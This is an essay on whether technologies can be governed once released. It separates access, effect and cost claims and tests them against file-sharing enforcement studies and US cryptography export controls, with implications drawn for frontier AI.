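# Claims that a technology cannot be governed once released: their track record and what it implies for frontier AI

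## What an inevitability claim says and how to test it

An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology will spread, or that people will use it, whatever governments do. Engineers, executives and campaigners have made such claims about file sharing, strong cryptography, the internet, 3D-printed guns, gene-editing kits and, more recently, the most capable AI models. People tend to make these claims when somebody proposes a rule, as an argument that the rule would impose burdens without achieving anything.

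Two statements from 1998 are typical. Andy Grove, who had run the chipmaker Intel for most of the 1990s, declared that "Whatever can be done, will be done", if necessary by a new industry "born without regulation". He called technological change and its effects inevitable and said that "Stopping them is not an option." In March, Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced a plan to clone human beings, told readers of *Wired*, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, who put the two quotations side by side in a 2024 essay, thinks speakers use such claims to shift the argument from "if" to "when" and avoid explaining why anyone should want the technology. That seems right about how the claims work in a debate, but they could still be true.

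### Invention and control after release

Seed's prediction was about an invention, the first cloning of a human. Grove's line also began as a remark about invention, though a fairly modest one. *Decision Time*, Surowiecki's (1997) review of Grove's management book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, quotes an earlier version, in which companies should expect a rival to build whatever they don't. Surowiecki called it a "useful platitude" and doubted that it meant much, because a firm could do so many things at any moment that it must leave most of them undone. Microsoft, for example, could no doubt have built a better handwriting-reading notepad than Apple's Newton, but it was far from clear that doing so made sense. By 1998 Grove had extended the line to cover regulators as well as rivals.

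The claim that matters for most regulation is that nobody can govern a technology once it is released. Governments regulate cars and medicines without supposing that anyone could have prevented their invention. So a person can think an invention is inevitable and still think that rules decide who uses it, when, and how safely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the view that inventions are inevitable. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, funding and fashion affect which capabilities come early, but a neglected technology keeps getting easier to build as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort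 is enough. Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false, either because some physically possible capability stays out of reach however long people work on it, or because people could develop it but never do.

The conjecture has no deadline, so nothing observed so far could refute it. It also has very little to do with control. Bostrom wrote that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws around them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, combined the two ideas in July 2026. Its researchers think people can't stave off superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) but can slow it down, and they want to delay it to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

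Looser versions of the claim draw on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Most scholars of technology reject this view and study how markets, institutions and social groups shape what engineers build. They have persuaded few people outside universities, according to *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). The essay's main example is an October 2025 lecture in which US Senator Bernie Sanders treated AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. But Sanders also called for a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy, so that the machines would not determine who gained and who lost. Someone can therefore believe that a technology's arrival is inevitable and still support many policies to deal with its consequences.

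### Six premises

There is no canonical text for the argument that nobody can govern a released technology. Speakers assemble it from parts, mostly these six:

1. Copies cannot be recalled. Once a file is on thousands of machines, no court or police force can find and delete every one.
2. Other countries will supply it. A national rule binds national firms, and foreign firms take over their customers.
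3. Users will evade the rules. People who want the thing will find a workaround, such as a foreign server or a false address.
4. Anyone can make it at home. Cheap general-purpose tools replace the factory that an inspector could have visited.
5. The skill is becoming common. A technique that once needed a specialist laboratory now needs a student with good instructions.
6. Someone will do it anyway. Among so many people and governments at least one will go ahead, so restraint by the others achieves nothing.

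These premises depend on different facts, and a technology can satisfy one but not another. The premise about copies applies to information and hardly at all to a machine the size of a bus. Whether foreign suppliers can fill a gap depends on whether they exist, how good their product is and whether their own governments let them sell it. Evasion depends on how much trouble ordinary users will take. Home manufacture depends on parts and materials as well as designs, and the spread of skill depends on how much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly write down. In its boldest form, the premise that someone will do it anyway adds a date to Bostrom's conjecture and drops its qualifications.

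Speakers seldom rely on one premise. Science Musings' column *Cloning humans* (September 1998) used three in a few paragraphs: anyone with the money would find the expertise, cloning entrepreneurs would find a country that permitted their work, and what can be done will be done. Combining premises makes the argument seem stronger than it is, because a critic who refutes one still faces the others. The premises also interact. If very few people have the skill, for example, foreign supply matters a great deal and home manufacture hardly matters.

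### Access, effect and cost

Even if we grant all six premises, it is unclear how much follows, because "you can't control it" can mean at least three things. The access claim, which is the narrowest, is that some determined people will always be able to get the technology. The effect claim is that rules will not noticeably change how many people use it, how soon, or with what harm. The cost claim is that rules may have some effect, but not enough to justify their costs.

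The access claim is nearly always true, including for heroin, forged passports and machine guns, so it is of little use to a legislator. To support the effect claim, a speaker needs numbers, ideally from before and after a rule or from places with and without one. The cost claim requires those numbers, an account of the rule's downsides, including lost freedoms and benefits, and a view on how to weigh them, so two people who agree on every figure could still disagree about the claim.

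In practice, speakers move from a claim about access to one about cost without establishing anything about effect. They point out that determined people will get round a ban, which is obviously true, then call the ban useless without offering figures and advise against bothering with it. The cloning column is a small example. It concludes that "there is very little anyone can do to stop it", relying largely on the claim that entrepreneurs will find a permissive jurisdiction. That would establish access for customers willing to travel, but the column leaves open how many would travel and whether the delay and expense would deter the rest. Supporters of regulation make a similar mistake when they show that a rule had some effect and treat the question of cost as closed.

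Bostrom made a more careful inference of this kind in an earlier work, *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that in a world of many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, it would be "exceedingly difficult to make a ban 100% watertight", at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large plants, and concluded that the limits of enforcement narrow the range of feasible policies. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought this too dismissive of partial measures. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he wrote that the locks on a house are well worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

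Nielsen had a second objection, which I take to be the more damaging one for effect claims in general.

Bostrom wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible. Nielsen replied that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed. Opposition did not end nuclear power, but it plausibly stopped or long delayed some types of reactor, mostly by making them too expensive to pursue, without an outright ban. Anyone who argues that demand makes a technology inevitable has to assume that rules and public feeling don't affect demand.

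The best-known support for the cost claim is the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in society and the economy that it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects are hard to predict early because a young technology can still change form, and its effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build routines around it. Other technologies then come to depend on it, which makes it hard to change later.

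Under Collingridge's dilemma, a technology can still be controlled at a late stage, although by then control "has become costly and slow", a phrase Croy (1996) quotes from the book in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct while their effects were still unknown, rather than giving up or trying to forecast better. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the work behind it, which may help explain its reputation as a proof of futility.

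### What it means for a rule to work

For the purposes of the effect claim, a rule works if it changes at least one of the following compared with what would have happened without it: how many people use the technology, how soon they get it, how much expense, effort or risk it involves for them, and how much harm results. The rule doesn't have to eliminate use or harm. These outcomes can also change separately. For example, a safety standard can reduce injuries without changing the number of users.

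Delay is the easiest to undervalue. Its value depends on what people do with the time. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives one use, which is to put defences in place before many independent powers hold the means of attack. Delay can also have surprisingly weak causes. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), mentions that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

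The value of a partial rule depends heavily on the kind of harm. For example, suppose 100 people would misuse a tool if they could, and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding. On average, five will succeed. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%.

If a rule stops 90 of the 100, expected successes fall by 90%, from 5 to 0.5. The chance of at least one success falls much less, to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

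This is an excellent rule if the tool is for stealing credit card numbers. But if one success would kill a million people, a 40% chance of it is intolerable, even though it is better than 99%. Getting the chance below 10% would mean stopping 98 of the 100. An opponent who says that somebody will get through and a supporter who says that the rule prevents nine crimes in ten may both be right about this rule. Bostrom drew the same distinction in 2002, when he wrote that imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be terminal with destructive self-replicating nanobots.

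The calculation favors the rule by assuming that it stops people at random, whereas real rules mostly stop casual and unskilled people. If ten of the 100 people are experts who each succeed with probability 0.2, and the other 90 are amateurs who each succeed with probability about 0.033, the expected number of successes is still 5. A rule that stops every amateur and no expert cuts that number by only 60%, to 2, and leaves a chance of 1 − 0.8^10, about 89%, that at least one attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success also grows over time. If ten people get past the rule every year, each with the original 5% chance, it reaches 92% after five years. Without the rule, and with 100 attempts a year, it would reach 99% in the first year.

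The assumption that attempts are independent may err in the other direction. For example, the published instructions might contain a mistake that makes everyone who follows them fail. The chance of at least one success would then be lower than the formula gives.

### Scoring a claim

An inevitability claim can be scored when it has a named speaker, a date, a checkable prediction, and an outcome to check it against. Many famous claims lack at least one of these. Grove's has a speaker and a year, but it is hard to imagine an event that would prove it wrong. Kurzweil (2001), in *Human cloning is the least of it*, was certain that human cloning would happen "soon", a word that can cover decades. By contrast, the February 2001 cover of *Wired* said that "Someone will clone a human in the next 12 months", and Morell (1998), in *A Clone of One's Own*, reported that Brigitte Boisselier, the scientific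 director of a company selling cloning services, expected the first human clone within two years. Both deadlines passed without a clone. People keep quoting vague claims for longer than precise ones, so a tally of the claims still quoted would make the people who made them look more accurate than they were.

Claims about control are usually conditional, so testing one also means checking whether its condition was met. "This will spread even if the government bans it" is a prediction about what happens under a ban. If the government never passes one, the technology's spread is no evidence that a ban would have failed. The evidence also has to match the type of claim. One leaked copy is enough to confirm an access claim, but testing an effect claim requires evidence of how use and harm changed.

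When a technology that was called inevitable never arrives, that does not show that a rule stopped it. The technology may have been harder to build than expected, or there may have been little demand for it. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists projects that governments delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time saw them as inevitable, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet. Maas concedes that in some of these cases the apparent reason was that the project looked unworkable or too expensive. But Maas also thinks the record is biased towards pessimism, because people remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while technologies that were never built get little attention and later readers assume they could never have worked.

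Predictions can also change their own outcomes. An executive who believes a product is coming regardless may hurry to build it first, which helps make the belief true. Seed's announcement had the opposite effect. Times Higher Education's *Seed plants an idea* (1998) reported that within a week of the publicity, President Bill Clinton, the US Congress and President Jacques Chirac of France were all calling for a ban.

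## File sharing: the premise that copies cannot be recalled

File sharing is the most favourable case for the premise that copies cannot be recalled. Songs are small files, ordinary CDs had no copy protection, and by 2000 millions of people had a computer that could copy a disc and an internet connection that could send the files to strangers. If being unable to recall copies ever means that rules make no difference, it should mean that here.

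### Barlow and the darknet paper

In 1994, five years before Napster, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published an essay in *Wired* called *The Economy of Ideas*. He argued that copyright had only ever protected the objects that carried a work, such as books and records. He compared the objects to bottles and the work to wine. On a network the wine could travel without a bottle, leaving the law no physical object to control. He concluded that intellectual property law "cannot be patched, retrofitted, or expanded to contain digitized expression", and he expected ethics and technology to provide most of the protection in future. The law professor Jessica Litman, in *Imaginary Bottles* (2019), took Barlow to have given the old system about a decade, but it has still not collapsed.

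Barlow said little about how the law would fail in practice. Four Microsoft engineers worked that out in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from peer-to-peer programs to discs copied among friends. (The word has since come to mean hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

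1. Any widely distributed object will reach some users in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if copying is possible and interesting.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The assumption about copyable objects can hold even if copy protection stops 999 customers in 1,000. The remaining customer might be an expert who can break the protection, or might have got a copy before the publisher added it. That person's copy then passes to everyone who wants it, including people who could never have broken the protection themselves. Protection on a mass-market file therefore has to stop every customer. The protection on DVDs failed to do this, and code for breaking it spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools.

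Biddle and colleagues predicted from this that every copy protection system would leak. A bill in the US Senate then proposed requiring watermark detectors in computers and players. They expected such a requirement to fail because people would strip out the marks or extract the secret keys from the detectors. They also predicted that a shop would probably earn more from unprotected files than from protected ones, because a locked song is worse than the free version. They advised the industry to compete on convenience and low cost.

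Biddle and colleagues were much less fatalistic about lawsuits. File sharing needs a way to put files in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a means of search. Courts could do little about most of these, but they could attack search, because lawyers can consult any index that is open to strangers. Biddle and colleagues expected legal setbacks for worldwide searchable networks to remain "severe", perhaps to the point where people fell back on sharing among friends. If those groups of friends were isolated from one another, even weak copy protection would be highly effective, whereas with instant worldwide sharing even the strongest would be useless. Real cases fall in between, where the outcome depends on how quickly copies spread. This is an argument about friction, meaning the added cost, delay, effort or risk that discourages use, even though the paper's most quotable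 line is that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle".

The engineers also limited their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, and this restriction is also relevant to copied AI model weights.

The forecasts about copy protection have held up fairly well. In 2009, Apple removed the locks from the music it sold on iTunes. Netflix and Spotify do lock what they stream, but their customers mostly put up with it because the services are easy to use, so the locks have hurt business less than the engineers expected. Congress never passed the watermark bill, so that forecast is untested.

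### Whom the courts could reach

Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept the index of who had what on its own servers. Every search went through the company, so it was the obvious party to sue. As Biddle and colleagues recount, judges first ordered Napster to refuse searches for particular artists, such as Metallica, and then to police its whole network for copyrighted material. As the catalogue shrank, users left, which shrank it further. Napster closed its service in 2001.

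Gnutella had no central index. A Gnutella program sent each search to a few neighbouring computers, which passed it on to their own neighbours. Nobody ran the network, and anyone could write a program for it. But copyright holders could still sue the companies that distributed the popular programs and made money from them. They could also sue the people who offered files, who were not anonymous because the network showed their internet addresses to other users. Most users downloaded without sharing anything, so a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the files, and lawyers could do the network a lot of damage by finding those machines.

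BitTorrent breaks a large file into pieces that the people downloading it swap, so downloaders normally upload as well. It has no search function, so people find files through websites that list them, of which The Pirate Bay is the best known. A court can go after a site's operators if their country cooperates. If it doesn't, a court elsewhere can order internet providers to block the site. Cyberlockers such as Megaupload went back to central storage. A user uploads a film to the company's servers and posts the link somewhere public. This was convenient for users, but police could seize the servers.

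For the companies behind the programs, Biddle and colleagues were too optimistic in thinking that Gnutella's substantial lawful uses put it in much the same legal position as email. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a company that distributes software with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for its users' resulting infringement, even if the software also has lawful uses. In 2010 a federal court applied that rule to LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, and ordered the company to disable it.

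Record companies also sued or threatened to sue tens of thousands of American users between 2003 and 2008. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier research and reports that these threats made people less inclined to share files but left most of the content available. It adds that action against individuals is costly and often brings bad publicity, so later efforts mostly targeted sites.

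That left the internet providers, which carry all this traffic and know their customers' names. Sony and other copyright owners sued one of them, Cox Communications, in 2018. Over two years, Cox had received notice of 163,148 incidents of infringement and closed 32 subscribers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026). A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a provider is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, so continuing to provide service despite knowing about infringement is not enough. A guest writer on Eric Goldman's blog predicted in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows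 Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that copyright owners would turn to Congress, but doubted that Congress would agree on a bill.

Cox was easy to find and could have disconnected subscribers at any time, so the technology did not put it out of the law's reach. The justices decided that the law should not hold it responsible. People who claim that a technology is uncontrollable tend to confuse companies the law cannot reach with companies that courts decide not to hold responsible. Together, *Grokster* and *Cox* establish a fairly clear rule in the United States that businesses built around infringement are exposed to liability and general-purpose carriers are mostly safe.

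### Laws aimed at users

Economists have estimated how much people's behaviour changed, which this litigation does not show, by comparing countries where enforcement suddenly tightened with neighbours where it did not.

On April 1, 2009, a Swedish law came into force that let copyright owners obtain the identities of suspected file sharers from internet providers. Nordstrom (2009), in *Sweden*, an Associated Press report from that week, cited exchange-point figures suggesting that traffic immediately fell by more than 40%, but first-week figures are a poor guide to what follows. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland over a longer period and estimated that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. The effects then disappeared almost completely, which they thought was probably because the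 authorities hardly enforced the law.

Total internet traffic is a crude measure of piracy, since it includes everything people do online. But music sales rose when traffic fell, and both effects then faded, as we would expect if fear had led people to buy music and then worn off. The effect on sales also seems to have been specific to music. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no significant change in sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

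Under a 2009 French law, known as HADOPI after the agency that administered it, an internet subscriber received two warnings for illegal sharing, and a third offence within a year could lead to court and a suspended connection. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) used weekly iTunes sales from the four major record labels to compare France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the average of the other five countries until March 2009, then over the next two years averaged 22 to 25% more than the comparison implied.

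Oddly, French sales began to pull ahead about eighteen months before the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and it had imposed no penalties by the time the data ended. Danaher and colleagues credit public awareness of the law, because the rise began just as parliament was debating the bill and Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. They found that sales rose by 30% in heavily pirated genres and by 7% in the others. This supports their explanation, but the estimates for individual genres are noisy, and the one for rap and hip hop is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only about a fifth of French music sales were digital at the time, so a 25% rise on iTunes was a much smaller rise for the industry as a whole.

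It is unclear whether the French effect faded. The gap between France and the other countries seems to narrow towards the end of the period, but Danaher and colleagues could not rule out that it had stayed the same throughout. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) cites the French and Swedish studies together as showing gains that diminished after six months. This is right about Sweden, but the French data are too uncertain to support it. For films, Danaher and colleagues' 2020 review cites a study of six countries with warning laws like the French one, in which cinema revenues did not rise.

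### Shutting and blocking sites

On January 19, 2012, the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, which held 25 petabytes of users' files and by one estimate accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Since the site disappeared everywhere at once, no unaffected country was available for comparison. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) therefore compared 12 countries by how much people in each had used it. In the United States, fewer than 2% of internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in the month before the shutdown, against nearly 17% in Spain. Sales rose most in countries like Spain, as would be expected if the shutdown pushed people towards paying. Danaher and Smith estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital film revenues by 6.5 to 8.5% over the following 18 weeks.

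Cinemas fared worse after the shutdown. *Piracy and box office movie revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that the average effect on box office revenue was negative, although films on wide release gained. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that pirates had been giving small films word-of-mouth publicity.

The shutdown also affected competing cyberlockers that had not been raided. Within days, two of them let users download only files they had uploaded themselves, which made the services useless for piracy, and many others followed.

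Seven months earlier, in June 2011, German police had closed kino.to, which had 79% of the German market for pirated video streams. The site only linked to films stored on other companies' servers. Aguiar and colleagues tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Visits to pirate sites fell by 4.5% in Germany relative to the other countries, and there was little sign that people moved to legal services. Even kino.to's own users cut their piracy by only about 27%, because they found other sites, some of them new. People who had never used kino.to but clicked on news stories about the closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mostly after reading articles that named alternatives or said users faced no legal risk. Six months after the closure, two sites each had about a third of the market and 17 others shared the rest, which would make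 the next raid harder.

The two cases probably turned out differently because the police removed different things. Anyone could easily rebuild a list of links while the films stayed online. Replacing Megaupload meant uploading an enormous number of files again, and links across the web stopped working in the meantime.

Blocking a site removes even less than closing one, because the site and its files stay online and internet providers in one country just stop connecting customers to it. British courts ordered the six largest providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 video sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. All users faced the same blocks, so Danaher, Hersh and colleagues compared people by how often they had visited the sites beforehand. People who had never used the sites should have been unaffected, so they served as the baseline for those who had visited every day.

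In each wave, visits to the blocked sites fell by 80 to 90%. What people did next differed:

| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Rose for torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Fell for cyberlockers, no fall for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fell | Up 7 to 12% |

The percentages are for people who had used the blocked sites, and they start from a low base. In 2014 the gain was 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits per person per month. Danaher and colleagues think that blocking works by making piracy more trouble. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses twenty has to find a new one, learn to use it and risk malware, which makes a paid service more attractive. Fear of the law seems a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced visits to both torrent sites and cyberlockers,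 and in 2013 only the cyberlockers lost visitors.

This reading is sensible, but some of the difference between 2012 and 2014 may come from the lack of a convenient alternative in 2012 rather than from the number of sites blocked. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and paid streaming was still new. The 2013 result is also fairly fragile, because it rests on ten groups of users, and the rise in paid visits is only marginally significant under a stricter statistical test. The data for each wave stop three months after the blocks, so the gains could have faded later, as the Swedish ones did.

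The headline figure for new customers also needs care. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks added 44,000 to 60,000 subscribers "per month", which they describe as 2.3 to 3.1% of Netflix's British growth over a year. If the blocks had added that many every month for a year, the share would be 28 to 38%. A single gain of about 3% fits the calculation better, because the estimate concerns whether people subscribed at all in the months after the blocks.

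### The case for cheap streaming

Legal services such as Spotify and Netflix may have done more than enforcement to counter file sharing. The timing in music suggests this, though it does not prove it. Worldwide recorded-music revenue fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to the industry body IFPI, during the same decade as the Napster and Grokster rulings and the mass lawsuits. Revenue recovered later, as streaming subscriptions spread, and reached $29.6 billion in 2024, with more than two-thirds coming from streaming. After inflation, that is still well below the level of 2000.

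More direct evidence comes from December 2007, when the broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes and piracy of them rose by about 11%, with no change in the law or its enforcement. The British data also support this. By Danaher and colleagues' own estimates, visits to paid streaming sites rose by about 14% over the half-year around the 2014 blocks among people who had never used the blocked sites. So the ordinary growth of legal services over a few months was at least as large as the effect of blocking 53 sites at once.

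But streaming alone can't explain the results of the experiments. Spotify was already available in Norway and Finland as well as Sweden when the Swedish law came in, so its arrival alone doesn't explain why Swedish sales jumped ahead of those in neighbouring countries in April 2009. The growth of Netflix also doesn't explain why the people most affected by the British blocks increased their paid viewing most. Enforcement had some effect of its own in these cases, and the effect was probably larger where people had a convenient paid alternative.

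The two are also hard to separate over the longer run. Napster in 2000 was free, easy to use and had nearly everything. If the courts had left it alone, a paid service with a similar catalogue would have found it much harder to attract customers, and record companies would have had less to offer in a licensing deal. This makes the success of streaming weaker evidence against enforcement than it first appears, though none of the studies tests the argument, because each looks at a single measure over weeks or months.

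### The access and effect claims

The access claim held throughout. After every ruling, raid and block described here, determined people could still get what they wanted, usually without much effort. The EU's intellectual property office estimated that internet users in the bloc visited pirate sites about ten times a month on average in 2022. Biddle and colleagues had cautiously predicted that efficient file sharing would survive "at least for some classes of user" and possibly for everyone. For films and television, the stronger prediction is close to the truth.

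The effect claim did not hold in general. In Sweden, France, Britain and the countries that had used Megaupload, purchases or use of legal services rose after enforcement, in each case relative to a reasonable comparison. Much of this research has industry connections. Record labels and film studios supplied sales data, IFPI paid one of the French study's authors to present it, and the research centre behind the British study receives money from the Motion Picture Association. These connections are a reason to treat the exact figures with caution, but not all the results favour the industry. The same team reported that blocking The Pirate Bay brought legal services no lasting gain.

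The evidence still supports a weaker version of the effect claim, that enforcement against file sharing usually had little lasting effect. The kino.to closure barely reduced piracy, the Swedish gains lasted half a year, and nobody knows what happened to the British gains after three months. When enforcement did work, it did so by removing a large store of files, making several sites hard to reach at once, or persuading people for a while that they might get caught, not by recalling the copies people already had. These effects wore off if pirates could easily rebuild what they had lost or if the threat turned out to be empty.

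The cost claim is still open. In their Megaupload study, Danaher and Smith point out that some people who lose access to a pirated film would never have paid for it, so they are worse off and nobody gains. Higher sales are therefore necessary but not sufficient for enforcement to be worthwhile. Danaher, Smith and Telang later wrote that they had "watched with concern" as others drew conclusions from the French study that it was never meant to support. That study tested only whether the law increased iTunes sales, not what the law cost to run or whether suspending someone's internet connection is a fair punishment for downloading songs.

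## Strong cryptography: the premise that other countries will supply it

Cryptography is the mathematics of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about fifty years after the Second World War, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption products. Opponents argued that foreigners knew the same mathematics, so foreign companies would sell whatever American ones could not. American firms would lose customers, and the rules wouldn't keep encryption from anyone. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Two leading opponents later concluded that the controls had worked for decades, although the episode became a standard example of a futile rule.

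### Key lengths

A digital key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone who intercepts a scrambled message and knows no flaw in the cipher has to try the keys one after another, so the work of breaking it doubles too. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^16 times as many, so breaking it takes about 65,000 times as much work.

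*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days in January 1996, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years. A 128-bit key, which became the usual length later in the decade, has 2^72 times as many possible values as a 56-bit key.

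### From munitions to the Clipper chip

After the war the State Department classed all cryptography as a munition, whether the customer was an army or a bank. Exporters needed a licence that named the product and the buyer, which was workable for a few large contracts but not for software sold through resellers. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that munitions law also had no test for foreign availability, meaning the existence of suppliers elsewhere who could fill the gap. Officials weigh foreign availability when they license goods with both civilian and military uses, but they could refuse a licence for cryptography even if the customer would buy the same thing in Switzerland.

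For decades this hardly affected business, because governments were almost the only buyers. Then computers began to exchange data, and in the 1970s two inventions made strong cryptography publicly available. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key, and the US government adopted it in 1977 and published it in full. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely over an open line without first agreeing on a secret key.

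The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrict cryptography research. One of its employees warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, and the agency imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. The National Research Council recounts that the talk went ahead and the agency lifted the order. From 1980 researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication. Foley (2019) notes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that foreign companies could meanwhile build their own versions of DES from the published description.

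Products were easier to control than papers. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if it used one of two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit probably satisfied neither side. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so the encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans. But even encryption this weak would have obstructed the NSA if a few percent of the world's messages had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording, and encryption makes that harder.

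In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different kind of control, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Its 80-bit key made it far stronger than DES. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which would release the halves to police with legal authority. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard.

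A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep Clipper's strong cipher while evading police access. Each Clipper call began with a block of data from which the police could recover the key, and the receiving chip rejected calls without a valid block. But the chip checked validity with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The discovery ended Clipper's political prospects, though few people had wanted the chip anyway. Since nobody had to buy it, its failure is weak evidence about what a compulsory scheme would have done.

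### PGP, the courts and the retreat

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Somebody posted it on the internet and it spread around the world. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge it. When an engineer named Phil Karn asked in 1994 about exporting a cryptography textbook, the State Department had similarly said that the book could leave the country freely but that a floppy disk with the same code could not.

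Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that source code is speech, so the government could not require a licence to publish it online. A district court agreed in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules and the rehearing never took place. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the export controls on encryption code were constitutional. People who publish designs for 3D-printed guns later used the same argument.

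The National Research Council's study came out in 1996, while Bernstein's case was under way. Its committee had 16 members, of whom 13 had security clearances and several were former officials. The committee called widespread private use of cryptography "inevitable in the long run", but thought policy could affect how quickly it spread and in what form. Senior intelligence officials held much the same view. They expected to lose access to foreign communications eventually, and wanted the controls to delay the loss. So the two sides largely agreed that strong encryption was coming, but disagreed about how much a delay was worth and who should bear the burden of it.

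The committee recommended making DES easy to export. Late in 1996 the administration offered this for two years to companies that promised to develop "key recovery", which would keep a spare key that the police could obtain. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules for all products with keys of up to 56 bits. By then customers wanted 128 bits, and in July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had broken a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

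On September 16, 1999, as a bill to end most of the controls was heading to the House floor, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. From January 14, 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. The government still reviewed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

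### Counting foreign products

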